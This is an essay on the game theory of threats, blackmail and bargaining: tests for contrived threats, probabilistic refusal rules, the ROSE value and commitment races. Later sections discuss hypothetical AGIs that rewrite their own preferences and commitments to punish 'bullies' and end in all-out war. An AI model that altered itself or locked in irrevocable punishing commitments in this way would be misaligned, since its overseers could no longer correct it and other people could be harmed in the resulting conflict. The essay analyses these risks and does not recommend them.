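The same words can be a threat or a warning, depending on the speaker's preferences. In 2012, the US Supreme Court considered a law under which states would lose their existing funding for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, unless they expanded it. Elhauge thinks this was a contrived threat, because Congress preferred the existing programme to none. If Congress had thought the existing programme was worse than nothing, the same law would have been a warning. Likewise, a reporter who offers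 to drop a story that she would otherwise publish is giving a warning, while a blackmailer with no other use for a secret is making a contrived threat. Elhauge notes that the law may still forbid the reporter's deal, because the deal keeps information from third parties.

This distinction is useful to an agent that wants to deter threats. If others know that the agent refuses to give in to contrived threats, they lose their reason for making them, but ignoring a warning just brings on the harm.

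But the prediction can be hard when the dispute is about a price. In 1942, a woman in wartime Greece borrowed drachmae worth about $25 and promised to pay back $2,000 after the war. A court later enforced the promise. Elhauge defends the ruling on the grounds that nobody had shown that the lender charged more than the going rate, and that he probably wouldn't have lent her anything without the promise.

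He contrasts this with a case from 1849, in which three whaling ships found a fourth stranded in the Arctic just before winter and bought its oil very cheaply. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. The rescuers would have made a good profit at the rate salvage law sets when there is no contract, so their threat to leave the oil behind was contrived. A lone food seller who demands more than his normal price, but would willingly have accepted it, is making the same kind of threat. If he could sell elsewhere at the higher price, he is only giving a warning.

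In two-sided bargaining, there may be no such rate to compare with. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 60 and a buyer would pay as much as 100. The seller's refusal to take 61 is contrived, because she would take it if she couldn't hold out for more, and the buyer's refusal to pay 99 is contrived for the same reason. Any price between 60 and 100 involves contrived threats by both sides, and Elhauge accepts that his test doesn't help here.

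The Ultimatum game is a simple case of this problem. A proposer who insists on keeping $9 would settle for less if he couldn't insist, and a responder who vows to reject $1 would take it if his vow couldn't influence anyone. Strikes are similar, such as the firefighters' strikes that a commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* mentions, in which the union and the city accuse each other of endangering the public.

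In the Ultimatum game, the aversion test counts the responder's rejection as a threat but not the proposer's low offer. The proposer would want to keep $9 even if the responder didn't care about money, whereas the responder would take the $1 if the proposer didn't care about money. This result is unhelpful, because a proposer who used the test could see nothing wrong with offering $1 and treat any objection as coercion.

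### When harm pays for itself

The cost test fails for threateners who have a reputation. Punishing one victim can leave the threatener better off if it persuades others to pay, and the test then no longer counts his demand as a threat. It would class a gang's demands as warnings if the gang extorts a whole street, but would class the same demand as a threat if it came from an amateur who tries it once.

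The obvious fix is to ignore anything the threatener gains by frightening other people. This makes the cost test much more like Elhauge's, which excludes such gains because nobody could build a reputation for carrying out threats in a world without threats.

Under this test, whether a landlord's eviction letter counts as a threat also depends on the housing market. If she can't find a replacement, evicting a tenant who doesn't pay may cost her more than letting them stay for free, and she may do it only to keep her other tenants paying.

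An agent that correctly identifies a threat may still be wrong to refuse it, as with taxes. Prisons are expensive, and a government wouldn't jail people for not paying taxes if that didn't change anyone's behaviour, so three of the tests class the penalty as a threat. But a government that knows you will never pay still has a reason to jail you, because letting you off would encourage others to stop paying. Elhauge sets aside cases where the state may compel people directly, since it doesn't need their agreement. That is sensible for a court, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether to pay.

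### Altering preferences to disguise a threat

If an agent yields to warnings but refuses threats, a threatener can try to turn his threat into a warning. Suppose he alters himself so that he gains 5 from punishing a refusal, instead of losing 10. He would now punish the target even if he had no hope of being paid, so his demand for 20 looks like an offer to give up something he enjoys. In the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, one commenter points out that other agents would therefore have an incentive to become sadistic. The commenter suggests defending against this by asking whether those agents would have altered themselves if they hadn't expected their victims to respond to incentives.

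Elhauge's test works in the same way. If people take on debts, make formal commitments or develop a vindictive character to make their threats believable, and wouldn't have done so without the prospect of making threats, the threats are still contrived. He criticises Schelling's definition because it depends only on what the threatener wants just before speaking, so a threat from someone who had already bound himself would count as a warning.

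The aversion test catches an agent that has learned to enjoy its victims' suffering. But it misses one that has altered itself to enjoy burning buildings, no matter who owns them, because that agent would burn yours down whether or not you minded. The test therefore has to account for why the agent acquired that taste.

So the target needs to know the threatener's history, and often doesn't. Another commenter imagines a man who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to leave yours alone. If he has always enjoyed it, refusing will lose you the car and won't discourage him. If he acquired the taste in order to extort people, a known policy of refusing might have stopped him from acquiring it. He may behave the same way in both cases. The taste for harm may also have been someone else's doing. A designer might build a machine that enjoys harming people in order to collect the payments. The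 machine would do the harm anyway, so the target has to apply the test to the designer.

People can change their own preferences without planning to. *Credible Threats*, a draft paper by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), models how making a threat can lead someone to want to carry it out. In one of its games, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept $3 and leave her $17, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing.

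In the model, frustration is the gap between what a player expected and the best he can still get. If the second player expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated, and he takes the $3. If he has threatened to punish her and thinks she believes him, he expects $13, so his frustration after a grab is 10. His anger then reduces the value of accepting by 10 × 17 × *θ*, where *θ* measures how much he wants to hurt someone who has frustrated him. Accepting is worth 3 − 170*θ* and punishing is worth 0, so he prefers to punish if *θ* is above about 0.018. Dufwenberg and colleagues report that threats also led to more costly punishment in their experiment.

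When he punishes her, he is doing what he wants at that moment, so a test based only on his current preferences would not detect the threat. Yet he ends up with $0, and he would have had $3 if he had said nothing.

### Whether refusal would deter

A different approach is to ask what refusing would achieve. One commenter on the blackmail post wants threateners to pick somebody else and traders to pick him. An agent could therefore ask whether the other party would have left it alone if they had known it would refuse, and whether it would have been better off left alone.

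This gives sensible answers in several hard cases. The extortion gang would go to another street if it knew the agent would refuse, so its demand is a threat even if punishing refusals is profitable. The tax authority wouldn't leave a known refuser alone, so the agent should pay. A starving customer doesn't want the only food seller to go elsewhere, so the seller's price isn't a threat, however high it is.

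But the answer also depends on how stubborn the threatener is. If he has bound himself to punish even people he knows will refuse, refusing doesn't deter him, and the agent would treat his demand like a tax bill. Threateners would then gain by making themselves that stubborn. An agent can avoid rewarding this by asking what the threatener would have done before he bound himself, but that again requires knowing his past.

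### A built-in classifier

People usually recognise a threat without using a formal test. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggests that "blackmail" may be a word for the feeling that you shouldn't cooperate, for reasons you can't fully inspect. If so, anyone following the rule "Don't respond to blackmail" would rely mostly on intuition to tell when it applies.

Kokotajlo has suggested giving an artificial agent something similar. The agent would choose by expected utility as usual, but it would also have a classifier, a component that estimates whether a situation belongs to a certain category. The classifier would score each action the agent considered on the question "would this constitute me being exploited?", and the agent would reject any action that scored too high. By exploitation he means that the other party benefits, so a threat exploits the agent only if the agent gives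 in. The classifier isn't meant to prevent someone from hurting the agent for no gain.

He also considers treating exploitation as an outcome with an enormous negative value, and suspects that this may be equivalent to a strict filter. The two designs could behave differently if someone found three tricks that the agent wouldn't recognise in time and offered to keep them secret in exchange for it giving in once now. An agent that only tried to minimise exploitation would give in once to avoid being exploited three times, while an agent with a strict filter would refuse.

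Kokotajlo recognises that adversaries might find adversarial examples, which here are cases that should count as exploitation but get past the classifier. An adversary could use altered preferences to disguise a threat, or divide one large demand into many small ones. Elhauge describes how a supplier can withhold goods one day at a time, with each day's delay costing little and making the next day's threat more believable. A classifier that judged each demand separately might let all of them through.

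Making the classifier more sensitive would cause false alarms. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 proposals a year, of which ten are threats. If its classifier catches nine of the ten but also rejects 5% of the honest proposals, the agent turns down about 50 good deals. If each deal was worth 5 and each threat would have left the agent 20 worse off, it saves at most 180 by using the classifier but gives up nearly 250. Kokotajlo raises this concern too, asking whether the classifier would be so clumsy that it hurt the agent in other ways.

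Even so, he thinks the problem may not be very hard. An adversary that is much more intelligent than the agent, or that can run a detailed simulation of it and try millions of proposals, would probably win anyway. He adds that if someone has used a simulation of the agent to find a way of taking a lot of its resources without triggering its exploitation classifier, that fact should itself trigger the classifier. The adversary would then succeed only if the agent didn't know about the simulation.

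This rule is a good defence against an adversary the agent knows about, because the agent doesn't have to find the flaw in a proposal that looks harmless. But the most dangerous adversaries will try to hide their simulations. The rule could also block good deals, since a trading partner might simulate the agent to find terms that suit them both. To tell an adversary from a trading partner, the agent has to judge how much the other side may fairly take, a judgment that also makes the Ultimatum game difficult.

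Kokotajlo thinks the agent could revise the classifier through moral and philosophical reasoning, while also applying the classifier to that reasoning so that nobody could argue the agent into becoming exploitable. This would block arguments that the current classifier recognises as attempts at exploitation. But if the classifier already has a blind spot, an adversary might be able to use it to persuade the agent to make the blind spot larger.

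## Rules for refusing threats, and what they cost

The simplest rule for responding to threats is never to give in, which deters threateners who know the rule and respond to incentives. But if someone threatens the agent anyway, it loses much more by refusing than by giving in. In the threat game it loses 100 instead of 20, and a driver in Chicken who won't yield to a committed opponent loses 100 instead of 1.

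Yudkowsky has proposed a rule that limits this loss. The agent sometimes gives in to an unfair demand, but just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post, sets out his solution for the Ultimatum game.

### Giving in by chance

Suppose the fair split of $10 is $5 each, but the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects 6*p* dollars. When *p* is just under 5/6, this is less than $5, so he has no reason to offer $4 instead of $5. The responder still expects about $3.33 from the unfair offer, whereas she would get nothing if she rejected everything under $5.

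The limit falls as the demand grows, from 5/7 if the proposer keeps $7 to 5/9 if he keeps $9. Yudkowsky wants the responder to go slightly further below the limit for larger demands, so that greedier proposers do worse. Yudkowsky doesn't intend this as retaliation, since the proposer may have made an honest mistake about what is fair, and the responder doesn't want to destroy everything the proposer would have earned.

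The same calculation works in other games. Let *F* be what the other side would get without the unfair demand, *D* what it gets if you give in, and *L* what it gets if you refuse. The demand doesn't pay as long as

*pD* + (1 − *p*)*L* < *F*, which means *p* < (*F* − *L*)/(*D* − *L*).

In Chicken, a driver who has committed to going straight gets 5 if you swerve and −100 if you don't, while a coin toss would have given him 2. If you swerve with any probability below 102/105, or about 97%, he does worse on average by committing than with the coin toss. Just below that limit, your expected payoff against a committed driver is about −3.8, slightly worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from never swerving. Mikhail Samin, who defends the rule, uses this example to argue that it is much better than never giving in.

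In the threat game, the threatener gains on average only if the target gives in more than a third of the time, so the target can remove the incentive to threaten by giving in with a probability just under one third. If it is threatened anyway, its expected loss is still about 73.

The table gives the expected payoff of someone who already faces a demand. The last two rows change how much the threatener loses by punishing in the threat game.

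| Situation | Highest chance of giving in | Always give in | Give in by chance | Never give in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of $4 out of $10 | 83% | 4 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Offer of $1 out of $10 | 56% | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Chicken | 97% | −1 | −3.8 | −100 |
| Threat game | 33% | −20 | −73 | −100 |
| Threat game, punishing costs 100 | 83% | −20 | −33 | −100 |
| Threat game, punishing costs 1 | 5% | −20 | −96 | −100 |

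How much better the chance rule is than refusing outright depends mainly on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. In Chicken, a crash is so bad for the bully that a 3% risk of one makes bullying unprofitable. But a threatener who loses almost nothing by punishing will profit unless the target refuses almost every time, and the target then does hardly better than by always refusing. A blackmailer with a stolen file can publish it in a few seconds, so the rule would do little for his victim.

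One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* points out that refusing low offers with some probability gives a proposer no better incentive than refusing every offer below a fixed minimum, and may tempt an optimistic proposer to make a low offer in the hope that it is accepted. That seems right. The advantage of the probabilistic rule is that the responder loses less when deterrence has already failed.

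### What you need to know

The rule requires knowing the threatener's payoffs, and it leaves him only just short of a profit, so misjudging them can make threats profitable. Suppose a target pays a third of the time because it thinks the threatener loses 10 by punishing, when he really loses 5. He then gains more than 3 on average from each threat. Samin advises refusing outright if you know nothing about the threatener's payoffs, and otherwise choosing a probability of paying low enough that you're certain the threat doesn't reward him. If he could lose anything from 2 to 10 by punishing, the highest safe probability is 9%, and the target expects to lose about 93.

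The rule also has to account for second attempts. A proposer could first propose to keep $9 and, if the responder refuses, offer an even split. He would get $9 five times in nine and $5 the rest of the time, which averages more than $7. The responder can prevent this by refusing to deal with him again, but then she will miss good deals with people who return because their circumstances have changed. She could instead turn down all early offers and use chance only for the last one, if she can tell which offer is last.

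The threatener must also believe that the target's choice is random. When the roll means the target should refuse, paying would still save it 80, so it needs some way to bind itself to the result. And an observer who sees the target pay once can't tell whether it pays a third of the time or always.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a real attempt to use the rule. Before a pay review, its author told his boss how likely he was to stay in his job after each possible rating: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. He didn't let his boss watch the roll, but he had offered a cryptographic way to check it, which the company thought unnecessary. He ran a risk analytics team, and a commenter warned that in most workplaces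 colleagues would see this as a nasty trick and stop trusting him.

People may already create similar incentives without deliberately randomizing. According to *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page by Yudkowsky, people in experiments almost always accept $5 out of $10 and reject offers more often the lower they are. They may be choosing at random, or each may have a different fixed minimum. A proposer who doesn't know how a particular responder will decide faces the same odds either way.

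### Disagreeing about what is fair

The chance rule starts from a fair outcome, and agents may disagree about what is fair. An equal split is an obvious choice for dividing $10, but for most other things it isn't clear what an equal split would mean. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten doesn't change what it prefers, so its choices alone can't show whether it has gained as much as another agent.

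Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, sets this problem aside by assuming a "magical" definition of fairness, then asks how to deal with an agent that has a different one. In his example, you and another agent play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, you each get 3 if you both cooperate and 2 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, you each get 12 if you both always cooperate and 8 if you both always defect.

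If the other agent insists on defecting once while you always cooperate, you get 9 and it gets 14. That is better for both of you than if you both always defected, but Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse. If you accepted, agents who could read your code would never offer you anything better.

But the other agent might honestly believe that the fair outcome is 11 for you and 13 for itself. Yudkowsky would reject that too, but would accept 10 for you and 11 for the other agent. Both of you do better than 8. The other agent gets less than the 12 it would get under your idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. It can accept for the same reason, since you get 10 instead of the 11 it considers fair.

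To find such an outcome, each agent lists concessions that are increasingly unfair to itself but also increasingly bad for the other, such as 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should be able to agree on an outcome. The agents must also account for each other's outside opportunities, because a smaller purchase at an unfairly low price doesn't penalise a buyer who can buy the rest elsewhere on the same terms.

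Yudkowsky's scheme requires outcomes in which both sides give up some value. The Ultimatum game has no such outcome if the responder can only accept or refuse, but the responder can create one by refusing with some probability. If the responder accepts an offer of $4 out of $10 with a probability of just under 5/6, the responder gets about $3.33 on average and the proposer gets slightly less than $5. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post, formalizes the 2013 idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

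In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves. You would then get 11 and the other agent 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But the other agent could claim you deserved only 8 and still get its 12. One commenter objected that an agent that disliked you even slightly would do this. Under Yudkowsky's version, the other agent loses something with each step away from your idea of fairness.

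Even honest disagreements waste money under the chance rule. If the proposer thinks that his fair share is $6 and the responder thinks it is $5, they lose a sixth of the money on average. If the proposer thinks it is $8, they lose three eighths. Disagreements can be much larger in negotiations over many issues at once, and the agents might then refuse each other nearly as often as if they never gave in. They could adjust their ideas of fairness after each failure, but an agent known to do this gives others a reason to hold out.

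### A standard that doesn't reward cruelty

The ROSE value, which a writer called Diffractor proposed in 2022, is an attempt to define a reasonable outcome without rewarding people for being able to do harm. It is easiest to follow when one player can act and the other can only pay. Suppose Bob has three options:

| Bob's option | Bob gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 40 | 10 |
| Cooperative | 30 | 60 |
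| Cruel | 35 | −200 |

The cooperative option has the highest total, 90, so Alice and Bob should choose it and use a payment to divide the 90. An older method, the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, starts from the option that puts Bob furthest ahead of Alice and divides equally whatever they gain by switching to the option with the highest total. The cruel option puts Bob 235 ahead, so he ends up with 162.5 and Alice with −72.5. He gains a lot from being able to hurt her.

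Under the ROSE value, Alice gives Bob 10, just enough to make cooperating as good for him as his favourite option. This leaves him with 40 and her with 50. The cruel option makes no difference, because he would never choose it for its own sake. When both players can act, the ROSE value is the average of two outcomes, one with each player moving first.

Diffractor calls the ROSE value threat-resistant, not threat-proof. If Bob got 50 from the cruel option, Alice would have to leave him with 50. He would gain by learning to enjoy cruelty, but only by as much as he enjoyed it, however much she suffered. Conditional threats are a harder problem because they aren't easy to distinguish from conditional rewards. Some games also have several ROSE outcomes, so the players still have to agree on one. Diffractor suggests that they bargain over that choice in the same way, and again over any remaining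 disagreement, so that less is at stake each time, but he hasn't proved that this works.

The method can also produce odd results when someone has already paid the costs. In one commenter's example, Bob has baked some bread that he can sell to Alice or throw away. Because he gains nothing by throwing it away, Alice can get it for a cent under the ROSE value, even if the ingredients cost him a dollar. To avoid this, he needs to agree on a price with her before he bakes.

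### Opponents who committed first

A standard of fairness helps only if agents are willing to settle for it. Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. If someone bound himself to demand $6 when $5 was fair, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability of just under 5/6. That person would get slightly less on average than if he had asked for $5, no matter how early he committed.

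In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that committing to a fair demand, and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are, doesn't solve the problem. He calls this proposal the Fair Policy. Even if everyone who wants a fair outcome has the same one in mind, he thinks the policy prevents conflict only if the other agents also adopt it or choose their own policies in response to yours.

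He doubts that nearly all agents would adopt it. They may face important negotiations before they become very good at reasoning, especially if they are racing to commit. Two agents can also accept the same decision theory as an ideal and still apply it differently, because they model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence about each other. Experience may not make their approaches converge either, since what works in bargaining depends on whom an agent has bargained with.

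You also can't count on the other agent to adapt to you. You refuse to let its demand determine your policy because it would exploit you if you did, and it may refuse to adapt to your policy for the same reason. It may also expect most agents to give in to a demand that it won't change. If it commits on that basis before it learns your rule, the rule can't deter it, and you will still have to carry out your refusal, or your small chance of refusal.

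How much this matters depends on how common undeterrable opponents are. In the threat game, outright refusal does better than always giving in only if fewer than one in five threateners would threaten a known refuser, and the chance rule has a similar limit. The table gives the highest share of undeterrable opponents at which each rule still does better than always giving in, assuming that all other opponents would exploit an agent that gives in but deal fairly with one that follows the rule.

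| Game | Never give in | Give in by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, with demands for $6 | 20% | 60% |
| Chicken | 3% | 51% |
| Threat game | 20% | 27% |

In Chicken, the chance rule is worthwhile even if half of the other drivers have already thrown out their steering wheels. In the threat game, it is only slightly more robust than outright refusal. If the punishment were 10,000, the chance rule's limit would fall to about 0.3%.

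The chance rule has another weakness if threateners can't tell their targets apart. The rule makes threats only just unprofitable, so a few targets who always pay can make it profitable to threaten everyone. If one target in ten always pays, the others have to reduce their chance of paying from 33% to less than 26% to keep threats unprofitable. If one in three always pays, the others must never pay. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem in 2013, writing that the penalty for unfair demands must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make such demands worthwhile.

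### Whether it matters who committed first

Samin argues that an agent's decision doesn't have to depend on when it learns something. If an agent in a game of Chicken learns that the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel, it can still swerve with the probability it would have chosen beforehand. It should treat a committed opponent like any other, because otherwise people would have a reason to commit themselves, or to send someone who has no power to negotiate. Firms already do something like this when they give complaints to staff who aren't allowed to offer refunds.

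Refusing threats can't mean ignoring everything that won't respond to you. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you should swerve. One critic pointed out that threateners therefore benefit from looking like boulders. Samin answers that an agent should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody created in the hope of making the agent swerve. That is sensible, but the agent has to know where the boulder came from, just as it has to know whether an opponent acquired a taste for cruelty in order to extort people.

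Ignoring the timing also doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection, because your opponent can ignore it too. DiGiovanni points out that an opponent who sees that you have committed to refusing high demands might ask for less. But you might equally accept a high demand after seeing that he has committed to it. If neither of you lets the other's commitment affect your choice, you are playing Chicken without seeing each other, and each of you will go straight if your starting beliefs make you confident enough that the other will swerve.

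In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), a commenter suggested going straight in Chicken just often enough to make a committed opponent regret not cooperating. Soto asks why the opponent should then accept your idea of fairness, rather than punish you for holding one too far from his own.

The Ultimatum game shows how little that punishment can cost the proposer. Suppose he announces that he will offer $4 to anyone who always accepts it and only $1 to anyone who uses the chance rule. A responder who uses the rule accepts the $1 with a probability just under 5/9. Her expected payoff is about 56 cents, compared with $3.33 if he had offered her $4, but he still expects almost $5. She can make him lose more by accepting large demands much less often, but that brings her rule closer to outright refusal. He could also apply the chance rule himself, believing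 that he deserves $6.

One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asks why a responder who can publish her rule first should settle for half of the $10. She could announce that she will accept with a probability equal to the square of the share she is offered. The proposer's best offer would then be two thirds of the money, but she would reject it more often than not and average only about $3. With a better-designed rule, she could get nearly all the money from a proposer who looked only at consequences. Another commenter replied that this would make her the one making the unfair demand, and that a proposer who resists threats would make sure she got less than $5.

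Yudkowsky's 2013 scheme, in which both sides accept losses to settle a disagreement about fairness, has a different incentive problem. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares our values, bargaining with one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy expects Friendly to back down without a fight and doesn't think a fight would be very damaging anyway. Clippy stays out of the scheme because, if it joined, Friendly would know that the worst conflict was ruled out and might demand more.

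Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joins. But Clippy couldn't check that promise without knowing what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out. DiGiovanni thinks this promise could be harder to verify than other commitments, because it concerns what Friendly would have done if it had believed something else.

### How much confidence the rules deserve

Yudkowsky's position is less settled than his remark about foolish agents suggests. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, replied that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't solve. He said he had been describing properties a solution would need, not a way to derive one.

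Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well. He points out that his argument concerns consequentialists in his narrow sense, and an agent that follows the chance rule isn't one, since it sometimes refuses when giving in would have better consequences. He worries that the first AGIs might be consequentialists, either because their designers used a standard decision theory or because consequentialist reasoning had worked well enough in other settings. They might then be caught in a race before they could change themselves.

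Greater intelligence might not get agents out of a commitment race. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of yourself. Improving makes it easier to beat a human but not your copy, which improves too. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. He accepts that the improvement in coordination might be much larger, but regards that as an extra assumption.

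These arguments don't imply that most agents would make extreme demands. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects only to the arguments that make this seem certain. Fair demands are safer because a wider range of agents will accept them. Kokotajlo adds that the incentive to bully others depends on how many you expect to give in. If many have defences against exploitation, a bully wastes resources and gets into fights, and the others may unite against him before he can do much harm.

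## The race to commit first

An agent that means to refuse threats should bind itself before anyone threatens it, and a threatener should bind itself before its target does. If two agents both see this, each has a reason to commit before the other, and so sooner than it otherwise would. Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. He wrote that people had been thinking about it since at least 2016, later moved the date back to 2009, and credited the researchers Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with describing one important version.

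### The argument

Kokotajlo's argument rests on five claims:

1. A consequentialist agent adapts to any commitment it learns about before it has made its own.
2. So the agent that commits first gets the better deal, provided that the other learns of the commitment in time.
3. Each agent can work this out and can bind itself.
4. An agent that commits early knows less about the world and about other agents than it would later, so it is more likely to commit to something foolish.
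5. It can't take the commitment back.

He concludes that each agent will tend to commit earlier than would be best for all of them, and that some will commit without knowing what the others have committed to. Here "early" means before the agent has learned much about the others, which needn't be early by the clock.

Knowledge gives an agent little protection in a commitment race. An agent that knows almost nothing can commit to a plan that benefits itself, and to war if anyone obstructs the plan. A consequentialist that knows about this commitment will go along with the plan, even if it also knows a great deal else.

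Kokotajlo accepts that agents will also want to learn more before they do anything drastic. But they must weigh this against the danger of committing second, so they commit sooner than they would if they could all agree to wait. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop and keep the larger share of a pot or pass and let it grow. By backward induction, the first player stops at once, although both would get more if they passed for a while. In a commitment race, if one agent plans to commit after ten days of thinking, the other does better by committing after nine, which gives the first a reason to commit after eight. The same reasoning brings the date forward to the first day, when both know least.

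A commitment race differs somewhat from the centipede game, where a player who expects the other to stop next turn should always stop now. In the race, an agent that is sure the other will commit on the first day should give way, because that is better than a clash. Two agents therefore collide only if each thinks it will probably be the only one to commit.

### Lock or wait

Chicken can show how likely that is. Before they set off, each driver either locks his steering wheel straight or waits, and neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. A driver who waited then swerves if the other locked. If both waited, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average.

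| | B locks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **A waits** | −1, 5 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks B will lock with probability *q*, locking is worth 5 − 105*q* to A and waiting is worth 2 − 3*q*, so locking is better when *q* is below 3/102, or about 2.9%.

This game has two equilibria in which one driver locks and the other waits. In a third, each driver locks with probability 3/102, which leaves the other indifferent between locking and waiting. The chance that both lock is then less than 0.1%, and each driver expects about 1.91, slightly less than the 2 he would get if neither could lock.

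A worse crash makes the equilibrium safer. If a crash cost each driver 10,000 instead of 100, each would lock about 0.03% of the time, and the average loss from crashes would fall to roughly a hundredth. But the drivers would have to judge each other much more precisely, because a driver who put the other's chance of locking at 0.02% should lock, and one who put it at 0.04% should wait.

If each driver believes that the other locks 1% of the time, each expects 3.95 from locking and 1.97 from waiting, so both lock and both lose 100. Beliefs that are about right on average can also cause many crashes. If half the drivers in a population put the chance at 1% and the other half at 5%, the average is 3%, almost exactly the equilibrium figure. But the first group all lock while the others wait, so a quarter of all meetings end in a crash and the average payoff is −23.5.

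The damage therefore comes from mistaken beliefs about the other driver. If both had accurate beliefs, the option of locking would do them almost no harm. This makes the fourth claim in Kokotajlo's argument the important one. A driver could improve his estimate by watching the other for longer, but he might then lose the chance to go first, so the pressure to commit early also pushes him to act on a poor estimate.

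### Two AIs that both refuse to be bullied

In Kokotajlo's own example, two consequentialist AGIs think briefly about game theory and commitment races, and each rewrites itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. Neither is trying to exploit anyone, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and end up in all-out war.

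Both solutions are well-known formulas for a reasonable agreement that start from what each side would get without one. The Nash solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is the agreement that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the best agreement in which each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Under either formula, the agreement stays the same if all of one side's payoffs are multiplied by ten, so neither requires comparing one agent's gains with another's.

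The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree in many simple cases, including an even division of money between two people who value it equally. But they can differ. Suppose two AIs have 100 units of energy to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first AI can use all 100, but the second can use at most 60. The Nash solution gives each AI 50, because 50 × 50 is larger than the product for any other division. The limit of 60 makes no difference, since it doesn't rule out an even split. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 62.5 and the second 37.5, so that each gets 62.5% of the most it could use.

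If the first AI has adopted Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second Nash, they demand 112.5 units between them. Each thinks the other is asking for 12.5 too much, and each has committed to punishing that. If they swap standards, they demand only 87.5 units and leave 12.5 unclaimed. So different standards cause a war only when each favours the AI that holds it. If each AI had chosen between the two standards by tossing a coin, they would clash a quarter of the time.

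Unlike the drivers, the AIs meant their commitments as a defence, and neither would have had to give up much to keep the peace. Kokotajlo doesn't think such disasters are the default outcome, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to deserve much more thought. He particularly worries that an AI that shares human values could get into fights with many other value systems, and writes that we might then wish we had built one that cared only about paperclips.

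### Incompatible demands

Economists have studied clashing commitments for much longer, starting with wage talks and political disputes, where negotiators often make public demands that would be damaging to withdraw. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) gave the first formal model of Schelling's ideas about such commitments.

In Crawford's model, two players divide a pie by announcing demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, each player gets what he asked for. Otherwise, each can stick to his demand or back down and accept what the other has offered. If both stick, they get nothing. Backing down carries a penalty. Each player learns his own penalty only after making his demand, and never learns the other's. Crawford found that even rational players can fail to agree, and that if large penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium includes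 some chance of failure.

That result may seem backwards, since commitments that seldom hold ought to be fairly harmless. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) has a version that makes the reason easier to see. Once the players have made incompatible demands, both see what backing down would cost each of them. It is either free or costs more than the whole pie, so each player is either flexible or stuck. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being stuck, and both plan to ask for half. A player who instead asks for nearly everything will get it 9% of the time, when she is stuck and her opponent isn't. She gets nothing the 1% of the time that both are stuck. Otherwise she can back down for free and take at least the half he didn't ask for. She expects at least 54% of the pie, so the even split isn't stable. The same reasoning rules out every other pair of compatible demands as long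 as the chance of being stuck is below one half.

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a bleaker conclusion using a model in which a bargainer pays a small cost to attempt a commitment, and the attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. If that probability is below 1, both bargainers try to commit to taking everything, and they end in conflict whenever both succeed. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, conflict occurs in 81% of cases.

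Each bargainer risks only what he puts into the attempt to commit. If your opponent has successfully committed to taking everything, you get nothing whether you fight or yield. If his attempt has failed, your own commitment wins you the whole pie instead of a share. A driver in Chicken is more cautious because he loses 1 by yielding and 100 by crashing. A bargainer who demands everything gives the other no such reason to avoid a clash. A smaller demand would give the other more reason to hold back, but because they choose at the same time, neither can show restraint first to encourage it in the other.

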